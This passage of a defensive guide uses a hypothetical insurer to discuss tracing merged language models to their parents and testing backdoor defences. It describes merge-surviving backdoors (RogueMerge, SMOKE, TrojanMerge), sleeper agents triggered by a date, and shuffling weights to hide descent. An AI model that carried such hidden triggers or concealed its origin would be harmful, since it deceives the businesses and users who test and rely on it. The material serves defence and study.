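The insurer knows least about the second fine-tuned model. The deleted parent may itself have been a merge. A record of its name would not help much, because its former owner may have removed the model card along with the weights, and someone else may since have uploaded a different model under the same name. The insurer can ask the publisher of the summarising model, but that person may not have kept a copy either.

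### When someone announces a flaw upstream

Suppose security researchers report a backdoor in a popular summarising model on the hub. With ordinary software, a company can search its list of packages and usually find out the same day whether it is affected. The insurer's list doesn't contain the summarising model, but the deleted parent could have been a copy or descendant of it.

When records are poor, finding no link in them is only weak evidence that none exists. If the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that its language model descends from the flawed one, and a search of the records would find such a link 30% of the time if one exists, the chance is still 7.2% after a search that finds nothing. If the records were good enough for a search to find the link 90% of the time, the chance would fall to 1.1%.

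Nobody is likely to warn the insurer either. Nguyen and colleagues followed up the models that a security database had flagged and found that the warnings stayed with the original models while copies and descendants spread. The database had flagged only 43 of the 419 models that publishers had declared as direct descendants of flagged ones. The total number of direct descendants would be about 1,400 if their publishers named a base model as rarely as publishers across the whole hub do. Only four of the flagged sentiment classifier's 24 descendants had switched to safetensors, and the hub's scanners had not checked most of the others. None of the recurring patterns that the researchers found in code using flagged models included a developer verifying where a model had come from.

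When businesses can't trace a model's lineage, most test its behaviour instead. One producer in the survey said they would respond to a flawed parent model by running "targeted evaluations on my model". This works well if the researchers have published the backdoor's trigger, because the insurer can put the trigger on a form and see how the model responds, even without knowing anything about the model's ancestors. Such tests can't rule out a backdoor whose trigger is unknown.

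Even if the insurer confirmed that its model descends from the flawed one, the model could be harmless, because merging usually disables a backdoor that wasn't designed to survive it. The insurer can use the lineage to judge how worried to be and which of its files to examine first.

If the doubt remains, the insurer can redo the merge without the summarising model and test the whole assistant again. It also has to decide whether to keep the language model running until that work is finished.

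## Can the weights themselves reveal a model's origin?

The insurer couldn't tell from public records whether its language model descends from the flawed summarising model, but it can examine the weights. Fine-tuned models keep most of their parent's weights, so an engineer can compare two models directly, regardless of what their publishers documented. These comparisons work well for establishing that two models belong to the same family, but much less well for identifying which members of the family went into a merge. The insurer needs to identify the merged models, since it already knows that its models share a base.

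### Comparing two sets of weights

The simplest method treats each model's weights as a long list of numbers and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. A score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, tried this on seven families of language models. Related pairs averaged 0.906 and unrelated pairs 0.034.

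Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA, a tool that can run this comparison on a laptop. It reads samples from the same positions in every model, so it needs only 100–300 MB of data from a model of about 15 GB. It picked the right parent out of eight candidates for all 13 models in its main test. It also works on converted files, whose hashes no longer match those of the original files. A compressed GGUF copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

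Light changes to a model barely affect such scores, but heavy changes lower them more. In *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), a related measure stayed at 0.996 or above after researchers folded adapters into GPT-2. Tang and colleagues found that the direct comparison score fell to 0.51 for Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on 700 billion more tokens, and to about 0.03 or less for versions of Llama 2 with whole parts of the network removed.

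### A test of independence, step by step

A score of 0.51 is hard to interpret without knowing how often unrelated models would reach it by chance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that calculates this probability exactly. It defines two models as independent if their training started from separate random weights, even if both learned from the same data.

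The test relies on the order of the units in each layer and has four steps.

1. Measure how similar the suspect's weights are to the candidate parent's.
2. Shuffle the candidate's units at random, moving each unit's weights with it. The shuffled copy gives the same answers as the original.
3. Measure how similar the suspect is to the shuffled copy, and repeat this with 98 more shuffles.
4. Rank the original score among all 100.

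If the models are independent, the candidate's original order is unrelated to the suspect's, so each of the 100 scores is equally likely to be the highest. The original therefore has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first by luck, which gives a p-value of 0.01. If the suspect descends from the candidate, it has inherited the order of the units, and the original should score higher than every shuffled copy. The p-value is valid whatever the training data, provided the candidate's training treated all units alike, as standard methods do.

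Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. Their test correctly identified all 69 related pairs, including those with Llemma. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the test didn't identify them as related.

### Thousands of candidate parents

An error rate of 1% applies to a single comparison. If an investigator compares a model with 10,000 unrelated candidates, about 100 will pass by chance. Keeping the chance of even one false match at 5% requires each match to have a p-value of 0.000005 or lower (0.05 ÷ 10,000). The test with 99 shuffles can't produce a p-value below 0.01. It would need at least 199,999 shuffles for each candidate.

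Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem with a faster version. It matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the matched units are in the same positions. With four units, a random matching has a 1 in 24 chance of being perfect. Real layers have thousands of units, and the test combines dozens of layers, so related models produced p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰. A p-value that small would remain convincing even after a search of every model on Hugging Face.

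Most other tools have no such guarantee, only an error rate measured on a small sample. ModelDNA made no false matches in 107 comparisons, but a tool with a true error rate of 2.8% would also make none about one time in 20. With that error rate, a search through 10,000 unrelated candidates would produce about 280 false matches. Bin Adil and Aamir interpret their result as no errors at this scale, not as proof that errors are impossible.

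### Comparing what models compute

A customer of an online service has no model files to compare. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for language models behind such services. The tester sends random prompts to the suspect model, its candidate parents and some unrelated control models, then counts how often each parent and control gives the same next token as the suspect.

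Suppose the suspect agrees with a candidate on 400 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 300. A lead that large would occur by chance less than once in 500,000 tests, while a lead of 320 to 300 would occur about once in six. The best candidate has to beat every other candidate and control by a convincing margin, and the required margin grows with the number of comparisons.

On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90–95% of the parents the test identified were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true ones. On the collection of smaller models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of parents found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of correct matches from 95% to 92%. With more prompts, the test detects slighter resemblances, some of which come from similar training data rather than descent. The 5% error rate set by the researchers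 accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. The choice of controls also matters. With four controls picked at random from this collection, fewer than 10% of the matches were correct.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, ran the test on 176 other models. The test found 91% of the true pairs and made one false match in 2,400. That is very accurate for a short list of candidates, but at the same error rate, testing each of 10,000 candidates would produce about four false matches alongside the true parent.

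An investigator who has the files can also compare activations, the numbers a model produces internally as it processes an input. Tang and colleagues found that REEF, a well-known method of this kind, classed all 672 pairs of unrelated models in their test as related. One reason is a bias in its formula, which gave two sets of random numbers a similarity of 0.976. A corrected formula lowered that to 0.001, but seven separately trained language models still had an average similarity of 0.69, probably because training on similar text leads to similar activations.

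Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, measures how much each layer changes the activations, and it classified every pair correctly. They used a cut-off of 0.5 for all the methods, which put REEF at a disadvantage because its related pairs averaged 0.889 and its unrelated pairs 0.728. REEF would still have made mistakes with a higher cut-off, because one Qwen model scored higher with an unrelated model than with its own fine-tuned version.

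### Which relatives went into the merge?

For a merged model, correct matches that don't identify the parent are a bigger problem than false matches. If the insurer's base is a Llama model, an independence test will correctly match the merged model to thousands of others fine-tuned from that base. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish a parent from a sibling.

Tang and colleagues' experiment with a merge has the same limitation. EvoLLM-JP-7B, a merge of three models, scored 0.80 to 0.81 with each of its parents. But the unrelated models in the study all came from other families, so the scores don't show whether a sibling left out of the merge would have scored lower. The output test may fail to identify any parent if two candidates contributed equally to the merge, because neither may have a clear lead over the other.

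Researchers have also tried to rebuild whole family trees from weights. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen found that the distance between two models' weights tends to grow with the number of steps between them in the tree. Their method, MoTHer, links models whose weights are close and uses the pattern of extreme weights to decide which model came first. The relationship between distance and ancestry can be loose, however. In *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026), a study of 13 image generators and five merges, distances measured with a fingerprint correlated with the known tree at only 0.46.

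Li and colleagues work out which model is the parent by adding a third model from the same family. Suppose a parent has the weights (0, 0) and its two children have (1, 0) and (0, 1). Measured from the parent, the children lie in unrelated directions, with a similarity of 0. Measured from the first child, the parent lies towards (−1, 0) and the sibling towards (−1, 1), with a similarity of 0.71, because both directions include undoing the first child's training. The model with the lower similarity is therefore probably the parent. This rule was right in 95.3% of decisions on language models, compared with 74.4% for MoTHer's. When two siblings were merged, the rule usually classified the result as a descendant of their shared base, but it doesn't identify the siblings.

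*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, by Horwitz and colleagues, uses the parents that publishers declared to map about 63,000 models as a network instead of a tree. The map has more than 65,000 links. If every model had at most one parent, there would be no more than 63,000 links, so at least 2,000 must lead to additional parents. Merged language models had 30% more influence than their unmerged siblings, measured by downloads of their descendants, so an error in a merge's ancestry may affect many users.

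The best way to identify several parents is to calculate each one's share of the merge, as Bin Adil and Aamir did for Monarch-7B. Their method uses task vectors, because the full weights of models from one base are too alike to separate. They also tested it on NeuralPipe-7B, a merge of two Mistral models whose maker had published the recipe. The method estimated the overall shares at 64% and 36%, and it closely reproduced how they varied from layer to layer.

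Deciding whether a model is a merge is harder, because adding a second candidate nearly always improves the fit a little. The tool therefore measures how much of the best single parent's mismatch a mixture removes. For NeuralPipe, the figure was 78%. An ordinary fine-tuned model can reach about 25% by chance, so the tool reports a merge only at 30% or more. Monarch-7B is a merge but reached only 22%, so the tool labeled it ambiguous, even though the tool's estimates of the parents' shares were accurate to within about one percentage point. Monarch-7B's maker had used DARE, which adds random noise, and two of the model's three parents had almost the same task vector.

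Ajibode and colleagues trained software to fill in missing metadata based on which settings appear in a model's configuration file, rather than on its weights. The settings offer clues because publishers who adapt a model tend to drop general ones, such as the one for randomness, and add task-specific ones. The software predicted the type of model with 97.7% accuracy and its task with 91.3%. It can also predict that a model is a merge, but it doesn't identify the parents, and anyone can edit a configuration file.

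### Fingerprints planted in advance

An owner can make a model easier to trace by training it to give a secret answer to a secret question. This kind of fingerprint is a backdoor with a harmless result, and merging weakens it as it does other backdoors. According to *CTCC* (2025), one such fingerprint, HashChain, stopped working even when the owner's model made up 80% of a merge. *DNF* (2026) reports that fingerprints with rarer triggers survive merging better.

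*MergePrint* (Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues, 2024) introduces a fingerprint designed to survive merging, using the same idea that RogueMerge uses for attacks. The method trains the owner's model so that the secret answer appears even in a simulated merge containing only a tenth of the owner's changes. In merges of two Llama 2 models, the owner could still detect the fingerprint when their model's share was 10%, whereas two older kinds of fingerprint nearly disappeared at shares of 50% or below. In a merge of three models, two of them with fingerprints, both secret answers appeared at least 93% of the time. Most fingerprints also survived merges of up to seven models.

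Other owners search for questions that their model already answers in an unusual way, which requires no extra training. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) reports perfect detection across a range of two-model merges. However, the second model in those merges was descended from the first, which probably made detection easier than it would be with a less closely related model.

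These methods help owners more than the insurer, which doesn't know the secret questions. The insurer would have to ask each publisher to check, and a publisher who had hidden an attack would have no reason to cooperate. If the insurer came across a strange response, it couldn't easily tell whether it was an owner's fingerprint or an attacker's backdoor.

Researchers have tried all these methods on few merges, or on none that they report separately.

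| Method | Merges in the tests | What it can identify in a merge |
|---|---|---|
| Independence test | None reported separately | A shared origin |
| Comparison of outputs | None reported separately | At most one parent, the most similar |
| TrFP | One with three known parents, and one merged model in each of seven families | Membership of the same family |
| Witness Overlap | Two parents, at 50/50 and 25/75 | The shared base, but not the contributors |
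| modelDNA | Two parents at about 64/36, and three at 36/34/30 | Every parent on the candidate list, with its share |
| MergePrint | Two parents, with the owner's share as low as 10%, and up to seven models | Every parent with a planted fingerprint |

### Hiding a model's descent

Someone who wants to hide where a model came from can shuffle its units so that its weights no longer line up with its parent's. When Tang and colleagues shuffled a Llama model in every way they could, its direct similarity to the original fell to 0.04, about the same as between unrelated models.

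Zhu and colleagues have a second test that withstands shuffling. In many language models, each layer has two tables of weights whose units must be in the same order for the model to work. The test matches the units of two models using activations from the first table, matches them again using activations from the second, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It clearly separated related pairs of models from unrelated ones, even after the researchers retrained a layer from scratch. But it lacks the first test's exact guarantee, and a more determined attacker might defeat it.

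TrFP also withstands shuffling, so Tang and colleagues tried training a model to evade it. The model evaded detection on the inputs used in that training, but not on the owner's private inputs. Tests that rely on outputs are more exposed to deliberate evasion. Nikolić and colleagues do not study such evasion, and *Stemma* (2026), which describes another output-based test, assumes that nobody has altered the suspect model or its service to evade the test.

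Shuffling is of limited use to an attacker who wants a model to be merged, because a shuffled model no longer merges properly with others from the same base. The insurer's merge worked, so its two fine-tuned models probably still have their original order, and direct comparison should work on them. Shuffling is more useful to someone who publishes a finished merge for others to run as it is. Training a new model on another model's outputs hides the connection more thoroughly than shuffling, because the two models then share no weights.

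### Testing the insurer's summarising model

The insurer could use modelDNA to estimate what its summarising model contains. It would enter the base model, the parent the publisher named and the flawed model from the researchers' warning as candidates. If the flawed model received a share of 40% and the mixture fitted much better than any single parent, the insurer would have strong evidence that the deleted parent was the flawed model or a close relative. A share near zero would make that unlikely, although a parent missing from the list can distort all the shares.

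The insurer can make this comparison only if someone still has a copy of the flawed model. A hub could remove that requirement by storing a fingerprint of every model before it is deleted. A modelDNA fingerprint takes up about 1.5 MB, so fingerprints of all 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face in July 2026 would need roughly 4.4 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

Even confirming a model's parent doesn't show that the model is clean, because a poisoned model and a clean one fine-tuned from the same base would both match that base. The changes that matter can also be very small compared with the shared weights. One fine-tuned version of Llama 2 scored 0.9998 against its parent, and modelDNA misclassified it as a copy.

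## Which defences stop a hidden attack from surviving a merge?

The insurer may know which models went into a merge without knowing whether any of them is poisoned. To reduce that risk, it can scan or clean each model before merging, restrict what each one contributes during the merge, or test and repair the finished model. Researchers have tried all three. Some defences nearly eliminate backdoors in image classifiers, but the results for language models are worse. The only defence that fully stopped RogueMerge's backdoor also removed about half of the improvement from merging.

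### Looking for the poisoned component

Zhang, He and colleagues couldn't detect RogueMerge by comparing the models' task vectors and looking for an outlier. They measured the distance between vectors, with 0 meaning they point in the same direction and 1 meaning they are unrelated. In the jailbreaking test, the malicious model's average distance from the others was 0.9634, within the honest models' range of 0.9625 to 0.9798. Grouping the models by their weights didn't work either. The task vectors of honest models trained for different tasks already point in nearly unrelated directions, so a malicious one doesn't stand out.

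Backdoor scanners look for the hidden behaviour instead. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one that tries to make a language model repeat the doctored examples it was trained on. The scanner then finds strings that recur in those examples and ranks them as possible triggers. It detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. However, a scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still raise no false alarms on 13 of them about one time in 20. If the false-alarm rate were that high and one model in 100 were poisoned, only about one alarm in 25 would be genuine.

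The 41 poisoned models all had backdoors with a fixed output, so the detection rate may not hold for other kinds. RogueMerge's backdoor also has a fixed output, a web address, yet it got past two other scanners. BAIT searches for text that a model is unusually likely to produce and raises an alarm at a score of 0.85, but the web address scored 0.38. GenLLMGuard tries to reconstruct the trigger, but the real one was not among its top 20 guesses.

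A scanner can still help if it finds prompts related to the trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a model that produces hateful text when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method's top suggestions for the trigger were phrases about being deployed. In another model, two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* switched off the model's refusals, and the method suggested role-play as an archaic character. None of the suggested prompts set off the backdoors, so an automatic test would have passed both models, but a person reading the list might have become suspicious. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for triggers in the weights instead.

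### Cleaning a component by further training

A business that can't tell which component is poisoned could clean them all, most obviously by fine-tuning each one on trustworthy examples. When Zhang, He and colleagues fine-tuned RogueMerge's malicious model on clean instructions before merging, the backdoor's success rate fell only from 99.3% to 98.3%. Training for longer didn't help. The clean examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it.

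They also tried distillation, which trains one model to imitate the answers of another, here a smaller Llama model. Distillation cut the backdoor's success rate to 59.8% but had less effect on the other three attacks.

| Success rate after merging (%) | No defence | Fine-tuning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 99.3 | 98.3 | 59.8 |
| Prompt injection | 49 | 49 | 45 |
| Jailbreaking | 69.8 | 58.3 | 65.5 |
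| System prompt extraction | 78 | 77.3 | 74 |

Neither method made the merged model noticeably less useful. Pruning, which sets selected weights to zero, did better against system prompt extraction, cutting its success rate to 37.3%. But the researchers chose which weights to prune using examples of the attack, which a business would have to obtain or guess.

Cleaning a model can even make the problem worse. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* describes SMOKE, an attack that hides a backdoor in one model that works only after merging. A trigger then makes the merged model comply with harmful requests. The researchers cleaned a Qwen model in three ways, either before or after merging it with another model. Pruning removed the smallest tenth of the weights, fine-tuning used 200 examples of safe behaviour, and a method called CROW trained the model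 to keep its internal calculations consistent from layer to layer when its input was disturbed. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded with the trigger, as a range across three merging methods.

| Treatment | Component cleaned before merging | Merged model cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95–96% | 95–96% |
| Fine-tuning | 94–95% | 3–25% |
| Pruning | 0% | 3–82% |
| CROW | 0% | 0–89% |

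Fine-tuning the component before the merge activated its dormant backdoor, which then worked on 96% of requests even without a merge. It also weakened the merged model's ordinary safety. With one merging method, the model complied with 63% of harmful requests that had no trigger. Pruning and CROW were reliable only before the merge, because they mostly failed on models merged with TIES. These results come from one pair of models and 120 requests, and the SMOKE paper calls them preliminary. They suggest that a business should clean components by pruning or CROW before merging and fine-tune only afterwards, but nobody has shown that this order works against other attacks. Fine-tuning before the merge also failed against RogueMerge.

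### Limiting how much each model contributes

A business can limit how much each model contributes to the merge without knowing which one is malicious. Norm clipping, which comes from federated learning, measures the length of each task vector and shrinks any that exceeds a set limit. In the opening toy example, A's task vector (+0.4, 0) has length 0.4 and B's (0, −1.0) has length 1. A limit of 0.5 leaves A's vector unchanged but halves B's to (0, −0.5), so B may lose half of what it learned even if it isn't malicious.

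Zhang, He and colleagues tested three limits against RogueMerge. Their utility ratio compares the merged model's scores on ordinary tasks with the base model's, so 100% means merging brought no improvement. The first four columns of figures are success rates over all the attack prompts.

| Size limit | Backdoor | Jailbreaking | System prompt extraction | Prompt injection | Utility ratio in the backdoor test |
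|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 69.8% | 78% | 49% | 132% |
| 1.5 | 80% | 46.5% | 67.7% | 45.3% | 130% |
| 1.0 | 40.5% | 40.3% | 68.3% | 44% | 123% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 29.5% | 66% | 36.7% | 112% |
| No limit and no poisoned model | 0% | about 14% | 7% | about 34% | 123% |

The strictest limit stopped the backdoor but lowered the utility ratio from 132% to 112%. Zhang, He and colleagues call such losses prohibitive, which seems too strong, because the poisoned model had inflated the ratio. A merge of unpoisoned models scored only 123%. Compared with that merge, the strictest limit lowers the ratio by 11 points and keeps 12 of the 23 points that merging added. An insurer worried about backdoors might accept that loss.

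The limit's effect on the other attacks varies more than the researchers suggest. They describe prompt injection as largely unaffected, but the strictest limit removed most of the attack's added success, bringing the rate within three points of that for an honest merge. System prompt extraction, by contrast, barely changed. Jailbreaking success fell by more than half but was still twice the rate for an honest merge.

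Plain averaging also limits each model's contribution. When the SMOKE researchers averaged the poisoned model with others, the backdoor worked on 92% of requests in a merge of two models, 88% with three, 17% with four and none with six. But averaging isn't reliable against every attack. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) averaged ten image classifiers trained for the same task, one of them poisoned with BadMerging. Although the poisoned model made up only a tenth of the merge, its backdoor still worked on 84% of images containing the trigger in one dataset and 27% in another. Their own stronger attack worked on at least 97% in both.

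Merging methods that discard part of each task vector are just as uneven as defences. When Li and colleagues used DARE to drop a random 80% of each task vector, the rate of harmful responses under the TrojanMerge attack fell to 14.2% on Llama 3, but on Mistral it stayed above 63% no matter how much DARE dropped.

### Avoiding suspicious directions in the weights

A defender can try to remove only the weight changes that carry the backdoor, rather than shrinking all of them. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this during the merge without knowing the trigger. The method creates a stand-in for the trigger, a small disturbance that changes the model's answers to pictures much as a trigger might. It then takes the weights that react most strongly to the disturbance and resets them to the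 base model's values. It also resets weights where the tasks interfere with one another. The remaining changes form the "safety-aware subspace".

Resetting a weight can also remove useful learning. In the toy example, marking the second weight as suspicious would reset it from 1.5 to the base model's 2.0 and erase everything model B had learned. The method therefore alternates between improving accuracy and improving safety until it reaches a compromise.

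*Backdoor Vectors* proposes subtracting the backdoor instead. The defender trains one clean model and one with a simple backdoor, triggered by a white square in the picture. The difference between their weights is a backdoor vector, which the defender subtracts from the suspect merge. This can work only if the attacker's unknown backdoor points in a similar direction. Pawlak and colleagues found some support for that. The backdoor vectors of BadMerging and BadNets (the simple attack from the earlier tests) had a similarity of 0.50 to 0.67, where unrelated vectors score 0.

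Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, repair the model after the merge with a method called LFPM. It requires a set of ordinary pictures, 10,000 in their tests. The defender looks for changes to these pictures that make the suspect model answer wrongly but leave the content recognisable. The defender then trains a new model from the base to answer correctly despite those changes, and merges it into the suspect model. The training is designed to suppress the backdoor whatever proportions the defender uses for this second merge.

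The table compares the results. All the models were image classifiers.

| Defence | Attack | Attack success, without → with defence | Accuracy, without → with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-aware subspace | TrojViT, in two of six models | 37.7% → 35.8% | 85.9% → 85.2% |
| Safety-aware subspace | TrojViT, in four of six models | 44.8% → 36.1% | 86.6% → 85.9% |
| Backdoor vector subtraction, developers' test | BadMerging, in one of ten models | 84.0% → 50.7% | 85.9% → 85.2% |
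| Backdoor vector subtraction, outside test | BadMerging, in one of six models | 98.4% → 64.2% | 63.6% → 42.9% |
| LFPM | BadMerging, in one of six models | 98.4% → 0.5% | 63.6% → 58.7% |
| LFPM | LoBAM, in one of six models | 86.1% → 3.8% | 58.4% → 54.5% |
| LFPM | BadMerging, adapted to defeat LFPM | 100% → 2.4% | 62.7% → 57.1% |

The safety-aware subspace did little when two models were poisoned. The attack success rates are averages over all six tasks, including those from clean models, and the backdoor still worked 85.6% of the time on one of the poisoned tasks. Six clean models scored 24.8% on this measure before merging, because classifiers sometimes choose the attacker's category by mistake. The defence removed only about 15% of the excess above that baseline with two poisoned models, and 44% with four. The figures without the defence already come from one of the best merging methods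 in the study. Plain averaging gave 53.8% with two poisoned models, so using a better merging method helped far more than adding the defence.

Yang and colleagues also say their method defends against BadMerging, because adding that attack raised the average success rate only from 35.8% to 36.4%. But they don't report how often the attack succeeded without the defence, so the small rise is weak evidence that the defence works.

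On a second dataset, backdoor vector subtraction cut BadMerging's success rate from 27% to 11%. The success rate of the stronger attack from the same paper fell from 97% to 65% on that dataset but stayed above 99% on the one in the table. Accuracy also held up much worse in the outside test, falling by 21 points. Pawlak and colleagues call the method a simple baseline rather than a final solution, which seems right.

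LFPM has the best results of the three defences, and it is the only one whose designers built an attack to get around it. It lowers accuracy by five points on average, but some tasks lose more. In the main BadMerging test, accuracy on satellite pictures fell from 62% to 46%, and on road signs from 43% to 33%. The repaired model might be useless to a business that needs one of those tasks.

None of this shows that the defences would protect a language model. With an image model, a defender can change every pixel slightly, and the model chooses from a short list of answers. With a language model, the trigger may be a phrase, and the attacker's output may be a long text with no fixed wording. Pawlak and colleagues say that the use of their method on language models has yet to be explored.

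### Testing the finished merge

A business has to test the merged model even if it has tested every component, because some attacks don't exist until the merge. Before merging, SMOKE's poisoned models refused every harmful request in tests, with or without the trigger. After merging, the trigger made the models comply with 86–96% of harmful requests. BEAT, a detector that looks for requests containing a trigger, also did much better after the merge. Given a triggered request and an ordinary one, it identified the triggered one 50–57% of the time on the poisoned components, little better than chance, and 94–100% of the time on the merged models.

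The test should cover the exact file the business will run. The SMOKE researchers also compressed a poisoned Llama model by rounding its weights, without merging it. The compressed version complied with 72.5% of harmful requests even without the trigger, although the original had refused them all. If an insurer tested its merged model and then compressed it to save memory, the test would not cover the model its staff use.

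Ordinary safety tests can catch many problems in merged models. One merge of seven Qwen models, including the poisoned one, complied with 92.5% of harmful requests that had no trigger, although none of the seven complied with more than about 4% on its own. The researchers attribute this to interference between the models, not to the backdoor. RogueMerge's jailbreaking attack needs no secret trigger, so testing the merged model with public jailbreaks would reveal that it complies about five times as often as a merge that hasn't been attacked.

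If the merge fails such a test, the insurer can look for the cause by leaving out one component at a time. The claims assistant's language model adds three components to its base, so this takes three more merges, each requiring little compute. If the failures disappear when the summarising model is left out, that model is the likely cause. With a split attack like TrojanMerge, leaving out either half should reduce the failures, which would suggest that both are involved.

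A passed test is much weaker evidence. Zhang, He and colleagues found that hidden triggers can also defeat behavioural probing. In SMOKE's main tests, which merged two or three Qwen models, the backdoored merges refused every harmful request that lacked the trigger, so they would have scored perfectly on a safety test that used those requests.

Trying possible triggers at random is impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and a tester who tried a thousand a second would need about 4,000 years to try them all. If 1,000 randomly chosen claims produce no errors, the insurer can be fairly confident that fewer than about 0.3% of similar claims would produce one, but that estimate doesn't apply to claims an attacker has chosen deliberately.

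The trigger for a hidden attack may look ordinary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well during evaluation but differently when their instructions contain a trigger such as a particular year. A model triggered by the year 2027 could pass every test in December 2026 unless the testers changed the date in its instructions.

Since tests can't rule out a trigger, it makes sense to keep monitoring the model in use. The monitor receives the trigger when an attacker sends it, and BEAT did well under that condition. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that read a model's internal numbers and detected with high accuracy when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, even though the trigger was not known in advance. The paper treats finding a trigger and detecting the moment a model turns as different problems. The second may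 be easier, but these monitors were built for models that turn openly harmful and might miss subtler harm, such as a wrong telephone number in a polite letter.

### Leaving untrusted weights out

The surest way to keep a stranger's backdoor out of a merge is not to merge the stranger's weights. Running the stranger's model separately is only a partial defence, because even an ordinary backdoor keeps its full strength there. But a backdoor in a separate summarising model can corrupt only summaries, and not the answers about insurance cover that it could also corrupt after a merge. The insurer can also remove a separate model as soon as someone reports a problem.

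Separate models are also often more accurate than merged ones. Yang and colleagues' six clean classifiers averaged 91.2% on their own tasks, while the best merges in the test with two poisoned models averaged 85.9%. In Zhu, Hu and colleagues' main test, the separate models averaged 83.2% and the undefended merge 63.6%. Accuracy on road signs fell from 94% to 43%.

Keeping the models separate takes more memory. If the insurer's language models have seven billion weights each, the base and two fine-tuned models take up about 45 GB instead of the 15 GB a merged model needs. Sending each request to one model would keep the amount of computation per answer about the same, but a request that needs both insurance knowledge and a summary would have to go through two. Separate language models also can't combine their skills in a single answer, which is often the reason for merging them.

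It is safer not to use the stranger's model. The SMOKE researchers recommend taking models from trusted sources, such as the official repositories of large technology companies. The insurer could take its base model from one of these and train its own additions on past claims. Going by Liu and colleagues' results, a hundred examples may be enough. This works for setting the tone of letters or summarising claims, where the insurer has plenty of examples. For a skill it has no data for, such as reading claims in a language none of its staff speak, it would have to buy the data, pay a supplier it can hold responsible, or accept the risk of using the stranger's model.

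## What can a business record, check and isolate?

If the insurer accepts a stranger's model, it can still make sure that the model it runs is the one it tested, and limit the harm if that model turns out to be bad. It can do this mostly with ordinary security controls. These are good at stopping someone from swapping a component after approval, but they can't prove that the approved component was harmless.

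### Hashes and signatures

The insurer can calculate a hash for every file when it approves a model, then recalculate the hashes each time a server loads the model and check that they match. Any change to a file changes its hash, and with SHA-256, a common hashing method, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

If the insurer copies the hash from the model's page on the hub, a thief who controls the publisher's account can replace the file and the hash together. The insurer avoids this by calculating the hash itself on the day it tests the model and storing it outside the hub.

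A signature links a file to whoever released it. The publisher uses a secret key to turn the file's hash into a signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. Only someone with the secret key could have made the signature. Since a model consists of several files, the publisher can list all their hashes and sign the list. If an attacker then changes the chat template or the configuration, the check will fail, even if the weights stay the same.

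| What happened | Does the file match the insurer's own hash? | Does the original publisher's signature check out? |
|---|---|---|
| The download was damaged | No | No |
| A thief with the publisher's password replaced the file | No | No, unless the thief also has the secret key |
| A stranger took over the publisher's abandoned account name | No | No |
| The publisher released a new version | No | Yes |
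| The publisher trained a backdoor into the model before signing it | Yes | Yes |

Neither check helps against a poisoned model whose publisher is the attacker. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns in its guidance on AI supply chains that such a check "only verifies integrity against the source". An attacker can also sign a counterfeit with a valid key of their own, so the insurer should get the public key from the developer's official site, not from the model's page.

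OWASP recommends hashes and signatures to compensate for the lack of strong provenance in published models. These are only a partial solution, because a signature identifies the publisher but not the models or data the publisher started from.

### The entry for the merged language model

In this hypothetical example, the insurer's merged language model exists nowhere else, so no public record describes it. The insurer has to write its own entry in its AI bill of materials, ideally during the merge, while the engineer still has the files and settings.

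| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Claims writer 3.2, merged on 2 November 2026 |
| Parents | Base model, insurance model, summarising model and letter adapter, each with its publisher, licence, exact version and file hashes |
| Coefficients | Insurance 0.5, summarising 0.5, adapter added in full with its own scaling factor |
| Merging tool | Name and version, merging method, order of the models, number precision and any random seed |
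| Tokenizer and chat template | Both from the base model, with their hashes |
| Converter | Name and version, amount of rounding, and hashes of the model before and after |
| Tests | Date, test sets and results, for the converted file that staff will use |
| Unknown | One deleted parent of the summarising model, the insurance model's training data, and the base version the adapter was made for |
| Person responsible | The engineer who approved the model, and a deputy |

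The order in which the models were merged belongs in the record because computers round their results, so the order can change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Two merges of the same models could therefore differ in their last digits and have different hashes, even if nobody tampered with either. If the engineer records the order and the precision, a colleague can repeat the merge and should get an identical file, which would show that nobody had added an extra model.

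The Coalition for Secure AI asks developers who train a language model on several sources of text to record the proportions cryptographically, so that nobody can secretly change the mixture and bias the model. The same reasoning applies to merging coefficients.

### Keeping the approved version

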